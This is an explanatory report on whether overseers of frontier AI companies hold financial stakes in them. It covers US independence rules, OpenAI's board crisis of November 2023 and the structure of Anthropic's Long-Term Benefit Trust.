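# Overseers of AI companies with and without a financial stake in them

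## What it means to have a financial stake in a company one oversees

A handful of companies build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Each has at least one overseer, meaning a person or body with formal power to supervise its leaders, such as a board of directors, a trust or a charitable foundation. Some overseers own a large part of the company, while others gain nothing when it does well. The difference matters most for a safety decision: whether to train, release, restrict, delay or halt a model that may be dangerous. Holding a model back usually costs the company money, while much of the benefit goes to people outside it.

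A stake is anything whose value rises or falls with the company's. The usual kind is a share, a unit of ownership. Options (rights to buy shares at a fixed price) and warrants (rights to receive further shares if a stated condition is met) are also stakes, because they gain value as the share price rises.

### Who directors answer to

Shareholders elect a company's directors, who choose and supervise the chief executive. In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, concluded that all the main mechanisms of accountability in company law push directors to put shareholders' financial interests first. It pointed out that only shareholders can elect, remove or sue directors, and that companies often pay directors in shares so that the two groups want the same thing.

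Directors also owe a fiduciary duty, a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty on behalf of someone other than themselves. In an ordinary company, they owe it to the corporation and its shareholders. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. Anthropic is a PBC, and so is OpenAI's for-profit company. This form gives a board legal protection if it holds back a profitable product. But shareholders still elect the directors of a standard PBC, and members of the public cannot sue those directors for getting the balance wrong. Anthropic gave this gap as its reason for adding another governance body.

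The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five trustees with the power to elect a majority of Anthropic's board. Anthropic described the trustees as "financially disinterested". The Trust does hold shares, called Class T stock, which give it its votes. Morley, Berger and Simmerman, three lawyers who helped design the arrangement, called the financial claim these shares represent "very small" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*. In 2026 Anthropic announced that the Trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, as a trustee. If Anthropic doubled in value, Bernanke and the other trustees would gain almost nothing through the Trust.

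The OpenAI Foundation is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI Group, the company behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints every director of OpenAI Group and can replace them at any time. When the current structure took effect in October 2025, the Foundation also held 26% of the company's shares, then worth about $130 billion, plus a warrant that pays out if the share price increases more than tenfold after 15 years. At that valuation, a 1% fall in the company's value would reduce the Foundation's holding by $1.3 billion. By September 2026 the stake had grown to nearly $200 billion, according to Not For Private Gain's *Update* (2026), a review by advocates who regard the restructuring as a loss for the public. OpenAI presents the shareholding as a strength because it ties the Foundation's resources to the company's long-term growth. The Foundation's directors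 do not personally own the stake.

### Independent directors can own a lot of stock

Anthropic calls the Trust independent, and OpenAI used the same word for seven of the eight Foundation directors it listed under the new structure, all except the chief executive, Sam Altman. In company governance, "independent" has a technical meaning, and an outsider can learn very little from it about who owns what.

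The listing manual of the New York Stock Exchange, or NYSE, shows why. Most companies on the exchange must fill a majority of their board seats with independent directors. A director qualifies only if the board finds that he or she has no "material relationship" with the company, and some ties rule a person out automatically:

- employment at the company within the last three years;
- more than $120,000 in direct pay from the company during any twelve months of the last three years, not counting director's fees and certain pensions;
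- a current job at a business that trades with the company, if the payments in any of the last three years exceeded $1 million or 2% of that business's revenue, whichever is greater.

The manual has further tests for auditors, relatives and executives who sit on each other's boards, but none for shareholders. The exchange explains that "the concern is independence from management", so even a significant shareholding does not by itself stop a director from being found independent.

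Under the NYSE tests, a director who has never worked for a listed company can be independent even if they own $500 million of its stock, whereas a director who earned $130,000 last year for advising its engineers is not.

These rules apply only to companies whose shares trade on the exchange, and a company doesn't need an independent majority if one holder has more than half of the votes for directors. OpenAI Group would presumably qualify for that exception if it listed there, since the Foundation alone appoints its board. But it must have an independent majority anyway, because the attorneys general of California and Delaware let the restructuring go ahead in return for commitments that include one. As Not For Private Gain points out, the same commitments let the board decide whether an outside interest compromises a director's independence.

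According to Faegre Drinker's *The Corporate Guide*, a director is disinterested if he or she has no financial interest in the specific transaction before the board. To be independent, the director must also not be "beholden" to somebody who does have such an interest. If a board is voting on whether to buy a warehouse from the chief executive, a director with no share in the warehouse is disinterested, but she is probably not independent if she also works for the chief executive in another business. Another director who owns 5% of the company and has no other connection to the deal can be both disinterested and independent, because she gains from a good price only as every shareholder does.

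Delaware, where most large US companies incorporate, linked independence more closely to disinterestedness in 2025. Independent directors of listed companies now have a heightened presumption that they are disinterested. A challenger can overcome it only with "substantial and particularized facts" that show a material interest in the transaction or a material relationship with someone who has such an interest, according to Haynes Boone's *Delaware’s Corporate Law Reform*. Nomination or election by an interested person is not in itself evidence against a director, under the amended text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The presumption has limits. In *Ayers v. Foley*, a June 2026 case about directors' pay, the defendants conceded that the award to the board was an interested transaction, according to *Delaware Chancery Interprets New Section 144’s Presumption of Disinterestedness* (2026).

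Delaware's test works well for self-dealing but poorly for AI safety decisions. If a board votes to hold back a model, no director is on the other side of a deal, and all shareholders lose in proportion to what they own. A director with a very large holding would therefore ordinarily count as legally disinterested, even though the vote might cost that director a fortune. Anthropic's phrase "financially disinterested" has a broader meaning, which is the useful one for judging overseers of AI companies. In this sense, a disinterested overseer has no stake in the company or in the decision at hand.

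### Rules that forbid the holding

Elsewhere in US law, owning shares in a company disqualifies a person from scrutinising it. The strictest rules apply to auditors, the outside accountants who check a company's books. The SEC (2021), the US securities regulator, does not recognise an accountant as independent if the accounting firm, its staff connected with the audit or their immediate families have any direct investment in the client, even a single share. The rule is more lenient about indirect holdings, allowing a person connected with the audit to own up to 5% of a diversified fund that invests in the client. Someone who inherits shares in the client must sell them as soon as practicable, and within 30 days of learning about them and having the right to sell. An auditor who owes a client bank more than $10,000 on a credit card, and does not pay the balance down in time, also ceases to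 be independent.

An auditor can fail the SEC's independence standard without proof that the share, or the credit card, changed the audit. The SEC's *Final Rule* on auditor independence describes independence as a mental state of objectivity and lack of bias, and acknowledges that outsiders can generally assess mental states only through external facts. An auditor therefore fails the standard if he or she is incapable of impartial judgment, or if a reasonable investor who knew all the relevant facts would conclude as much. Deloitte's *Qualifications and Reports of Accountants*, a 2026 copy of the rule, still gives its purpose as independence "both in fact and in appearance". The SEC was reviewing its independence requirements in 2026, and its chief accountant denied in June that the aim was to weaken them, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Chief Accountant Hohl Dispels Rumors of Weakening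 Auditor Independence Rules* (2026).

Ownership limits are looser for the audit committee, the group of directors who hire and supervise the auditor, than for the auditor itself. The federal rule, in the eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees* as of June 2026, forbids members to accept any consulting, advisory or other compensatory fee from the company beyond their pay for board and committee work. The ban also covers fees to a member's spouse, or to a law firm or bank in which the member is a partner or executive. But the rule does not forbid members to own shares. It excludes "affiliated" persons, meaning those who control the company or are under common control with it, and it offers a safe harbour to anyone who holds no more than 10% of any class of voting shares and is not an executive. A committee member could therefore own 9% of a company in which the auditor may not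 own any shares. In this respect the committee's rules resemble those for other directors, because Congress and the SEC tightened members' independence from management but left their ownership mostly alone.

A federal criminal statute, 18 U.S.C. 208, prohibits executive branch employees from taking part "personally and substantially" in a particular matter in which they have a financial interest. The Office of Government Ethics' *Interpretation, Exemptions and Waiver Guidance Concerning 18 U.S.C. 208* (2009) sets out two conditions that narrow the offence. First, the matter must focus on specific parties or an identifiable class. A regulation for meat packing plants meets this condition, but a workplace safety regulation for every employer in the country does not. Second, the matter must have a direct and predictable effect on the official's financial interest, although the dollar amount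 is irrelevant. An order to halt one company's model would seem to meet both conditions easily for an official who owned that company's stock.

Some small holdings are exempt. The Office of Government Ethics' *Exemption Amendments Under 18 U.S.C. 208(b)(2)* (2002) raised the threshold for interests in securities from $5,000 to $15,000, and a 2026 copy of the Code of Federal Regulations still gives the higher figure for publicly traded stock. Agencies can set stricter rules. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, prohibits certain employees from owning commercial bank stock, and an employee who buys $2,000 of it in breach of that ban cannot rely on the exemption. Officials may also obtain written waivers if the interest is too small to affect their integrity or, for advisory committee members, if the government's need for their expertise outweighs the conflict.

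Section 208 of Title 18 of the U.S. Code also treats the financial interests of an official's spouse or minor child as the official's own, along with those of any organisation the official serves as an officer, director or trustee. OpenAI Foundation directors are private citizens, so the statute does not apply to them. If it did, the Foundation's shares would count as an interest of every director, though none of them may spend the proceeds on themselves. The SEC has a similar provision for auditors who serve as voting trustees of a trust that holds a client's securities, unless they have no authority over the trust's investments. Read literally, that provision might also cover Anthropic's trustees, because their trust holds Class T stock, which is a security, but the stock has almost no financial value and so gives little reason for concern.

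### Shareholders, third parties and AI safety

The two sets of rules conflict because they protect different people. Boardroom rules protect shareholders, who own the company but don't run it. Managers may overpay themselves, buy rival firms for prestige or hide bad news, and scattered shareholders can do little about it. A director with money in the company has a personal reason to object. So owning shares looks like a qualification for the job, and a company can supply it by paying directors in shares.

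Auditors and bank examiners protect people whom a company might mislead or harm, such as lenders, depositors and future buyers of its stock. Existing shareholders may gain at those people's expense, at least for a while. Owning shares gives an overseer the same financial interest as those shareholders. That helps in a boardroom, but it gives an auditor a motive to overlook misleading accounts, because the auditor profits from them until the truth comes out.

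Judging by Anthropic's case for the Trust, AI oversight seems similar to the examiner's job. Anthropic argued that the usual governance arrangements serve the public less well as a company's externalities grow, meaning its good and bad effects on people who never agreed to the transaction. It gave pollution and systemic risk from banks as examples, and expected AI's externalities to be larger than any before. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI's commitments to the attorneys general similarly require OpenAI Group's directors to consider only the mission, not stockholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions. However, the Foundation that appoints those directors is one of the largest stockholders.

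Unlike a bank examiner, the Trust and the Foundation choose directors and have missions that arguably depend on a company that stays competitive. Anthropic maintains that its safety research requires frontier models, which commercial success helps to pay for. Managers can also be the source of the danger. A chief executive who races ahead for prestige may endanger shareholders along with everyone else, and an owner with billions to lose in a disaster has good reason to intervene.

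Officials with a conflict of interest can also step aside and let a colleague decide. But if a safety overseer's stake created a conflict in every major model release, stepping aside each time would leave the overseer with very little to do.

How much an overseer's financial stake matters depends largely on how often safety and revenue conflict. Anthropic wrote that they don't conflict in most day-to-day decisions, and that it built the Trust with "extreme events" in mind. If that is right, an overseer with or without shares could do the work of an ordinary board member for years before facing a decision that required an examiner's detachment.

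## OpenAI's board without equity and the events of November 2023

In November 2023 OpenAI's board, whose three outside directors owned no part of the company, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. He was back in the job within five days, and two of the three outside directors left the board. The dismissal is probably the best-known case of directors without shares putting a company's value at risk, but it is an awkward test of their safety judgment because they did not present it as an attempt to stop a dangerous model.

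### The rules OpenAI adopted in 2019

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, benefits all of humanity. By 2019 its leaders thought they needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff, so OpenAI announced a partnership, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes while the nonprofit's board kept control (OpenAI, 2019).

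OpenAI called its for-profit arm a "capped-profit" company. Investors in the first round could earn at most 100 times their money, so an investor who put in $10 million could receive up to $1 billion. Any profit beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit, and OpenAI expected to set lower caps in later rounds.

A cap of that size does little to make an investor patient. Someone whose $10 million has grown to $50 million still gains from every further rise in profits until the return reaches $1 billion. The arrangement also gave the nonprofit a financial stake, though a remote one, because it collected only what was left after investors reached their caps. The 2025 restructuring removed the caps, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*.

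Two other rules applied to directors. Only a minority could hold "financial stakes in the partnership" at one time, and only directors without such stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the nonprofit's mission. OpenAI's example was payouts to investors and employees, but the wording seems broad enough to cover a decision to hold back a profitable model. In that respect the voting rule goes further than Delaware's usual test of disinterestedness.

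Investors and employees had to sign agreements that OpenAI LP's duty to the OpenAI Charter, a statement of the organisation's principles, came first, even if they lost their entire stake as a result. OpenAI printed such terms in big purple boxes at the start of the paperwork. The operating agreement of OpenAI's LLC, as quoted by Not For Private Gain, also ranks the duty to the mission above "any obligation to generate a profit".

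OpenAI did not say in its announcement who would decide whether a vote involved a conflict, or whether a stake held through another organisation counted. The second question mattered in 2019 because Reid Hoffman sat on the eight-member board and his charitable foundation was one of the investors.

### Who held equity in 2023

By November 2023 the board had shrunk to six members. Three were OpenAI employees: Altman; Greg Brockman, the company's president and the board's chair; and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

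In its statement on the dismissal, OpenAI (2023) confirmed that the independent directors held no equity. Altman had told a US Senate committee in May 2023 that he had none either, though he had investments in companies that might do business with OpenAI. OpenAI's statement did not cover Brockman or Sutskever. Both probably held some equity, because OpenAI had set up the partnership partly to offer it to employees. If they did, the board was at its limit for members with equity, since two is the largest minority of six.

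The three outsiders made up only half of the board, so under ordinary majority voting they needed an insider's support to remove Altman, which Sutskever provided. The 2019 rule would have barred Sutskever from voting if he held equity and if dismissing the chief executive counted as a decision in which investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

### From Friday to Tuesday

On Friday, November 17, the board announced that it was removing Altman as chief executive. It said a review had found that he was "not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered its ability to do its job. The announcement gave no example and did not mention a particular model or a safety test. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as chairman but expected him to stay at the company. He resigned within hours, as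 Fortune (2023) reported, and three senior researchers followed.

Altman's firing came as OpenAI employees were in the final stages of selling shares to investors led by Thrive Capital, a venture capital firm, at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. The deal could have closed as early as December. By Saturday, three former employees who had planned to take part no longer expected a sale, or expected a lower price, according to The Information's *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing*. By that night the sale looked safe again, as staff worked to bring Altman and Brockman back.

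On Sunday Altman returned to OpenAI's headquarters, but the board declined to reinstate him and replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Microsoft then committed to hiring Altman, Brockman and any other OpenAI employee who wanted to join them in a new AI research subsidiary. Microsoft was OpenAI's largest backer, with a pledge of up to $13 billion, and also supplied computing hardware.

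By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees, or 97%, had signed a letter to the board, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the remaining directors reinstated Altman and resigned. They also accused the board of having "undermined our mission and company" by how it handled his dismissal. Sutskever signed too, after publicly apologising for his part in the dismissal, which left D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner as the directors opposing the staff's demands.

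Investors were also applying pressure. Vinod Khosla, an early backer, called on Shear to quit, Thrive was trying to arrange Altman's return, and several venture capitalists were looking into legal action. Competitors were trying to recruit OpenAI's researchers, and some of its customers were approaching the AI developers Anthropic and Cohere in case the trouble continued. On Monday night the three directors were still refusing to give in.

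The board gave in on Tuesday. Altman was chief executive again by late that night, and the share sale was going ahead again at the same $86 billion valuation, as The Information's *Thrive-Led OpenAI Tender to Continue After Altman Returns* reported. The investors planned to buy up to $1 billion of stock, and possibly more. Divided equally among 770 employees, $1 billion comes to about $1.3 million each. That overstates what current staff stood to receive, because former employees and existing investors could also sell.

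McCauley and Toner left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Altman later regained a seat.

### What the people involved said later

OpenAI hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate, and published a summary of its conclusions in March 2024. The firm found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require removal. It attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had not expected the dismissal to destabilise the company. These findings deserve some weight, but WilmerHale was working for a company that had already reinstated Altman, and OpenAI did not publish the full report.

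Much more came out under oath in *Musk v. OpenAI*. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor, sued in 2024, claiming that Altman and Brockman had turned a charity into a business to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, and former directors described Altman's dismissal to the jury.

Toner testified that the events began when Sutskever approached her with serious concerns about Altman, according to the live coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026). She said the problem was a pattern of behaviour involving honesty, with no single decisive act. She learned about the release of ChatGPT from screenshots on Twitter, which did not surprise her because she was used to the board being badly informed. She came to believe that Altman had little interest in helping the directors oversee the company. Sutskever testified that he had been weighing his concerns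 for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

McCauley's deposition was similar. She had joined in 2018 believing that OpenAI's structure would help it resist pressure from investors, but the structure depended on OpenAI's leaders keeping the board informed. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, in testimony reported by Piedmont Exedra, a local news site. She said the board's concerns included resistance to oversight, lies, and complaints from senior managers. She also said she had increasingly doubted whether the nonprofit's board was meaningfully overseeing the business, at a time when she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise.

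Shivon Zilis, a director from 2020 until earlier in 2023, supported Toner's account of the ChatGPT release. She said the entire board had expressed extreme concern that ChatGPT came out without any communication to directors. She also complained that the law firm's investigation had not made public what really happened. Zilis has children with Musk, and his lawyers represented her at the trial, so she is not a neutral witness.

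Murati's testimony is harder to place on either side. She said that Altman had undermined her and set executives against each other, and that problems with him continued after his return. Yet she had wanted him back. She said that OpenAI was "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board had not followed a process that people could trust. According to Fortune (2026), when Altman texted her during his absence to ask how things were going, she replied "Sam this is very bad".

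The trial did not settle which of these accounts is right, so the directors' testimony remains sworn evidence that no court has accepted or rejected. On May 18, 2026, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The jurors did not rule on whether OpenAI had violated its nonprofit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states (Washington Examiner, *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*).

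### Did owning no shares free the directors to act?

There is a simple argument that the directors' lack of equity affected what they did. A director with 1% of OpenAI would have held a stake worth about $860 million on paper, at the price in the pending share sale, and would have thought hard before endangering it. D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner had no equity to lose. They removed a celebrated chief executive weeks before the sale, then held out for days while customers, investors and nearly all the staff turned against them.

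The dismissal itself is weaker evidence than it looks that directors without equity act differently. Boards of shareholders also fire chief executives who mislead them, so a director with a large holding might have voted the same way. And if WilmerHale was right that the directors didn't expect to destabilise the company, they did not knowingly give up value for the mission on Friday and may simply have misjudged the reaction.

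Their behaviour over the following days is more informative. By Monday it was clear that the company might collapse, but the three outsiders still refused to reverse their decision. Disinterested overseers who believed they were right should act in roughly this way, but so might people who were stubborn or had just staked their reputations on a decision. Still, it is hard to imagine three directors with $860 million each at stake holding out for as long.

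Sutskever was an employee and probably held equity, yet by Toner's account he started the process that led to the dismissal, so any stake he had did not stop him from acting. He then changed sides after a weekend of pressure from colleagues. The share sale may have influenced him, but so may the prospect of the organisation he co-founded collapsing, and one case isn't enough to separate those motives.

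Altman had told the Senate that he owned no equity in OpenAI, so in that respect he was like the three directors who removed him. His lack of shares didn't make him easier for them to oversee, since a person can want a company to grow quickly for reasons unrelated to its share price.

The board's stated reason also limits what the episode can show about safety decisions. The directors said they acted because they couldn't rely on what Altman told them, which is related to safety because a board that gets bad information cannot judge whether a model is fit to release. An Atlantic article based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, summarised in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, links their decision more closely to safety. It describes Altman as seemingly trying to get around safety processes, and mentions a breach of the rules of the Deployment Safety Board,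 which reviewed models before release. The directors found that Altman had not been forthcoming about the breach.

At the trial, Musk's lawyer went further and contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School and a paid expert witness for Musk's side, testified that a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be harmless. But Schizer was assuming that the allegation was true, and the jury never decided whether it was.

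None of these events was a vote to withhold a model that the company wanted to sell. Shareholders' interests can conflict with the public's in such a vote, whereas both groups are better off with an honest chief executive.

### Why the decision did not hold

The board had the legal power to choose OpenAI's chief executive and used it twice in three days, but it couldn't make anyone work for the person it chose. If every employee who signed the letter had left, Shear would have led a company of 23 people.

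Threats of mass resignation usually fail because employees would have to find new jobs and their team would break up. Microsoft removed most of these obstacles by offering everyone at OpenAI a job with the same colleagues and the same boss. Signing also became safer as the list grew, since no chief executive can punish 97% of the staff. Microsoft itself had little to fear from a walkout. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said he would back Altman whether Altman returned to OpenAI or joined Microsoft.

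The share sale probably made employees quicker to sign the letter, but the public evidence doesn't show how many would have signed without it. They had a financial reason to want Altman back, because his removal had thrown the sale into doubt and his return restored it. However, their letter was about the mission and the manner of the dismissal, and many of them admired Altman. Carrying out their threat to leave would also have damaged the value of the shares they hoped to sell, unless Microsoft made up the loss. But the threat worked without being carried out, which preserved the sale.

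OpenAI's 2019 rules were of little use in November 2023. They restricted who could hold a stake and vote on the board, and as far as anyone knows the three outsiders met that standard. But employees, Microsoft and the venture capital firms held stakes, and each group could hurt the company by withdrawing something it needed. Everyone who signed the partnership's paperwork had agreed that the mission came before their returns. That agreement might have helped the board in court, but it did not oblige employees to keep working at OpenAI.

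The directors also made their own position worse by accusing the chief executive of a lack of candour without giving the staff any examples. If Toner's account is right, they had no single incident that would have made the case briefly, only a long accumulation of smaller ones. Altman and Brockman had a much simpler message. McCauley testified that she and other directors heard reports of the two men telephoning employees to say, "There's been an evil coup." The board's first interim chief executive wanted Altman back, and the employee who had first raised the alarm signed the letter against the board.

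Large shareholdings might have given the directors more credibility with investors, who could no longer say the board had nothing to lose. They might also have made the directors more careful to line up support from Microsoft and senior staff before acting. But shares would not have given them advance notice of ChatGPT's launch, because part-time directors depend on managers for most of what they know, whether or not they own stock. A majority owner would also have faced the same threatened walkout. The legal scholars Fan and Nguyen link the friction on the board to OpenAI's structure, in which a nonprofit with a safety mission controlled a business that needed to make money.

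The evidence on motive modestly favours directors without equity. The evidence on power is less favourable, and most of it concerns things that a rule about shareholdings cannot provide. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that the outgoing directors' replacements did not have "the same kind of safety experience". If that is right, the board lost two members and some of its ability to judge models because of the failed dismissal.

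Unlike the board of 2023, a future board that wanted to halt a model could show the staff evidence about the model instead of asking them to condemn a popular colleague. This advantage might be small. Toner testified that making AI models is "more like alchemy than chemistry", with no clear-cut way to test whether they are safe. The board would probably have to act on mixed results, and would need employees who were about to lose money to accept its interpretation of them.

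## How Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust works

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, who have no financial stake in the company, elect four of its seven directors. The directors supervise the company's managers. The trustees don't vote at board meetings or approve models. OpenAI's outside directors in 2023 also owned no equity, but they sat on the board themselves.

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and adopted a new charter, which sets out its share classes and voting rights. Under this charter, the Trust chooses four of the seven directors, and the co-founders control the election of the other three. One of the Trust's four choices also needs approval from outside the Trust, so the Trust can choose only three directors on its own, one short of a majority.

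### A trust with a purpose and a single share

An ordinary trust holds property for particular people, who can sue trustees who misuse it. Anthropic's Trust is a "purpose trust" under Delaware common law, so its trustees serve a stated aim instead of named people. The Trust has the same purpose as the company, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly and for humanity's long-term good.

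That purpose requires the trustees to use their powers to ensure that Anthropic strikes the balance required of any PBC, not to put safety above everything else. The trustees have no financial stake in how Anthropic strikes that balance. A purpose trust has no beneficiary who can sue the trustees, so the trust agreement or a judge has to determine who can enforce the trust.

The Trust's power comes from one share of Class T stock. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the Trust held 1,000 of these shares until September 17, 2026, when Anthropic merged them into one. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its stock market listing, the stock now has no economic rights, so the Trust would receive nothing if Anthropic paid a dividend.

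Anthropic has five classes of common stock since the listing, and three of them carry votes but no claim on profits.

| Class | Main holders | Claim on profits | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | The public and the co-founders | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | Yes | None, unless the law requires them |
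| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | No | 50.1% of the general vote |
| T | The Trust | No | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | No | Certain limited matters |

Class T stock lets the Trust elect and remove its directors, but gives it no vote on ordinary shareholder business. The Trust must also receive advance notice of some major actions. *Anthropic's corporate structure*, by the LessWrong writer loops (2026), gives two examples from the charter in force that September: the transfer of a sufficiently capable model and the transfer of a majority of the company's shares.

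On loops's reading, the Trust could stop company decisions only through the directors it elects. Trustees who were notified of a plan they disliked could not veto it themselves, and would have to persuade those directors or replace them. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), an article in the Swiss business magazine Bilanz, however, describes the Trust as able to stop company decisions.

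### The trustees

The Trust has places for five trustees, and four were serving when Anthropic issued its final prospectus:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, a global health charity, and used to be a managing director of the charity evaluator GiveWell;
- Richard Fontaine, chief executive of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in national security;
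- Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chair, whose appointment Anthropic announced in July 2026;
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist who shared in the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and who joined in October 2026.

The fifth seat has been vacant since August 2026, when Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left to become an Anthropic executive (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*).

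Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. Only Shah remains. The others were Jason Matheny of the RAND Corporation, Kanika Bahl of the charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of Effective Ventures US, and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation in September 2026.

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), drawing on the final prospectus, explains that trustees now choose their fellow trustees by majority vote after notifying the Nominating and Governance Committee of Anthropic's board. Trustees serve one-year terms, which they may renew without limit. Anthropic has also said that trustees select new members in consultation with the company.

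This arrangement prevents the investors and founders, whom the trustees are supposed to check, from voting them out for costing the company money. It also prevents any outside group from voting them out for being too timid. Because terms are short, each trustee depends every year on the goodwill of the others, which could help them remove a bad colleague or a stubborn dissenter. With four trustees in office, a majority presumably means three, so two could block an appointment to the empty seat.

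Kevin Frazier, who directs the AI Innovation and Law Program at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that selecting five people as trustees was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". He thought the founders' role in picking the first trustees could either help preserve Anthropic's mission or cast doubt on the trustees' independence.

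When it appointed Bernanke, Anthropic (2026) said that trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its managers and investors. A fixed fee for serving would not break the ban on equity or count as a stake, because it wouldn't rise with the share price. The ban doesn't apply to the directors the trustees elect, who may hold Anthropic stock.

### How the Trust got its four seats

The Trust began as a "Long-Term Benefit Committee", which Anthropic wrote into the documents for its first large funding round in 2021. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. Anthropic reworked the legal structure in the meantime, and created the Class T stock when it closed its third large round in 2023.

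Morley and colleagues described a plan for the Trust's share of Anthropic's five-member board to grow from one director to two and then three. The steps depended on dates and on how much money Anthropic raised, with a majority guaranteed within four years. Anthropic said it started slowly because it wanted time to correct mistakes in an untried structure, and because it thought young companies work best with simple governance, while checks become more important as a company's effects on society grow.

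The board later grew to seven seats, and in February 2026 the Trust gained the right to elect four of them. Anthropic stated on April 14 that Trust-appointed directors now formed a majority. The statement was quoted by spokeydoke, a professor who posts about AI governance.

The Trust's directors soon lost their majority, because Jay Kreps, one of the four, resigned in May 2026 and the Trust had not replaced him by October 7. This left three directors for the Trust (Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan) and three for the shareholders (Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi). The charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie if he had no conflict of interest in the vote. For more than four months, he could therefore have won any such vote that split the board evenly between the two groups.

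The trustees were responsible for filling the seat, so nobody took the majority away from the Trust during those months. They may have had good reasons to wait, such as the approaching listing. But an overseer whose influence depends on appointments has less of it while a seat is empty.

### The founders' share

Before the listing, ordinary shareholders elected two directors, and the holders of preferred stock, mostly investors, elected a third. All three seats now go to a general vote, which the founders control.

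Anthropic's founders control 50.1% of the general vote through one share of Class F stock, held by a company called Founder LLC. *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026) lists Founder LLC's members as Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. A majority of them decides how to vote the share, so any four can elect a candidate whom all other voters oppose. Issuing more stock does not reduce the founders' percentage.

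If the co-founders cannot reach a majority, the Class F share is voted in the same proportions as the Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg. The share disappears once Founder LLC has had fewer than three of the seven co-founders as members for 90 days.

Founder control is common in technology companies. Of the 31 that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of stock, according to figures Lichtenberg took from the finance professor Jay Ritter. Founders' votes would usually secure them the whole board, but at Anthropic they secure only three seats. The Trust could in principle assemble a majority to dismiss Dario Amodei as chief executive, though he could probably remain a director as long as four co-founders supported him.

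The people who vote the Class F share have a large financial stake in the company, although the share itself has no economic value. Each co-founder owns about 240 million Class A shares, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price of $83. They have pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The remaining 20% is worth about $4 billion per founder, so even if they count only that part as personal wealth, a safety decision that cut the share price by 10% would cost each of them about $400 million.

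Amazon and Google held 14.6% and 13.4% of the company's stock after the offering, but their Class N shares cannot vote in general elections. The investors who lost influence in the listing were instead the holders of voting preferred stock, who had elected their own director. The founders now decide who fills that seat. They know the technology better than those investors and have said they care about the mission, but they are also among the people an overseer is supposed to supervise.

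### The seat that needs a second approval

Zinner notes that one of the Trust's four seats has an additional approval requirement. The board's nominating committee can refuse the Trust's choice for this designated seat, and the matter then goes to a vote of employees.

The employees vote through Class E stock, which Anthropic created for the listing. The co-founders get none. Class E shares are worth nothing and carry votes "only on certain limited matters", but many employees also own other Anthropic stock, which they received as part of their pay.

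The founders and the Trust can each fill three of the board's seven seats without the other. If the board divided along those lines, the designated director, who holds the seventh seat, would cast the deciding vote.

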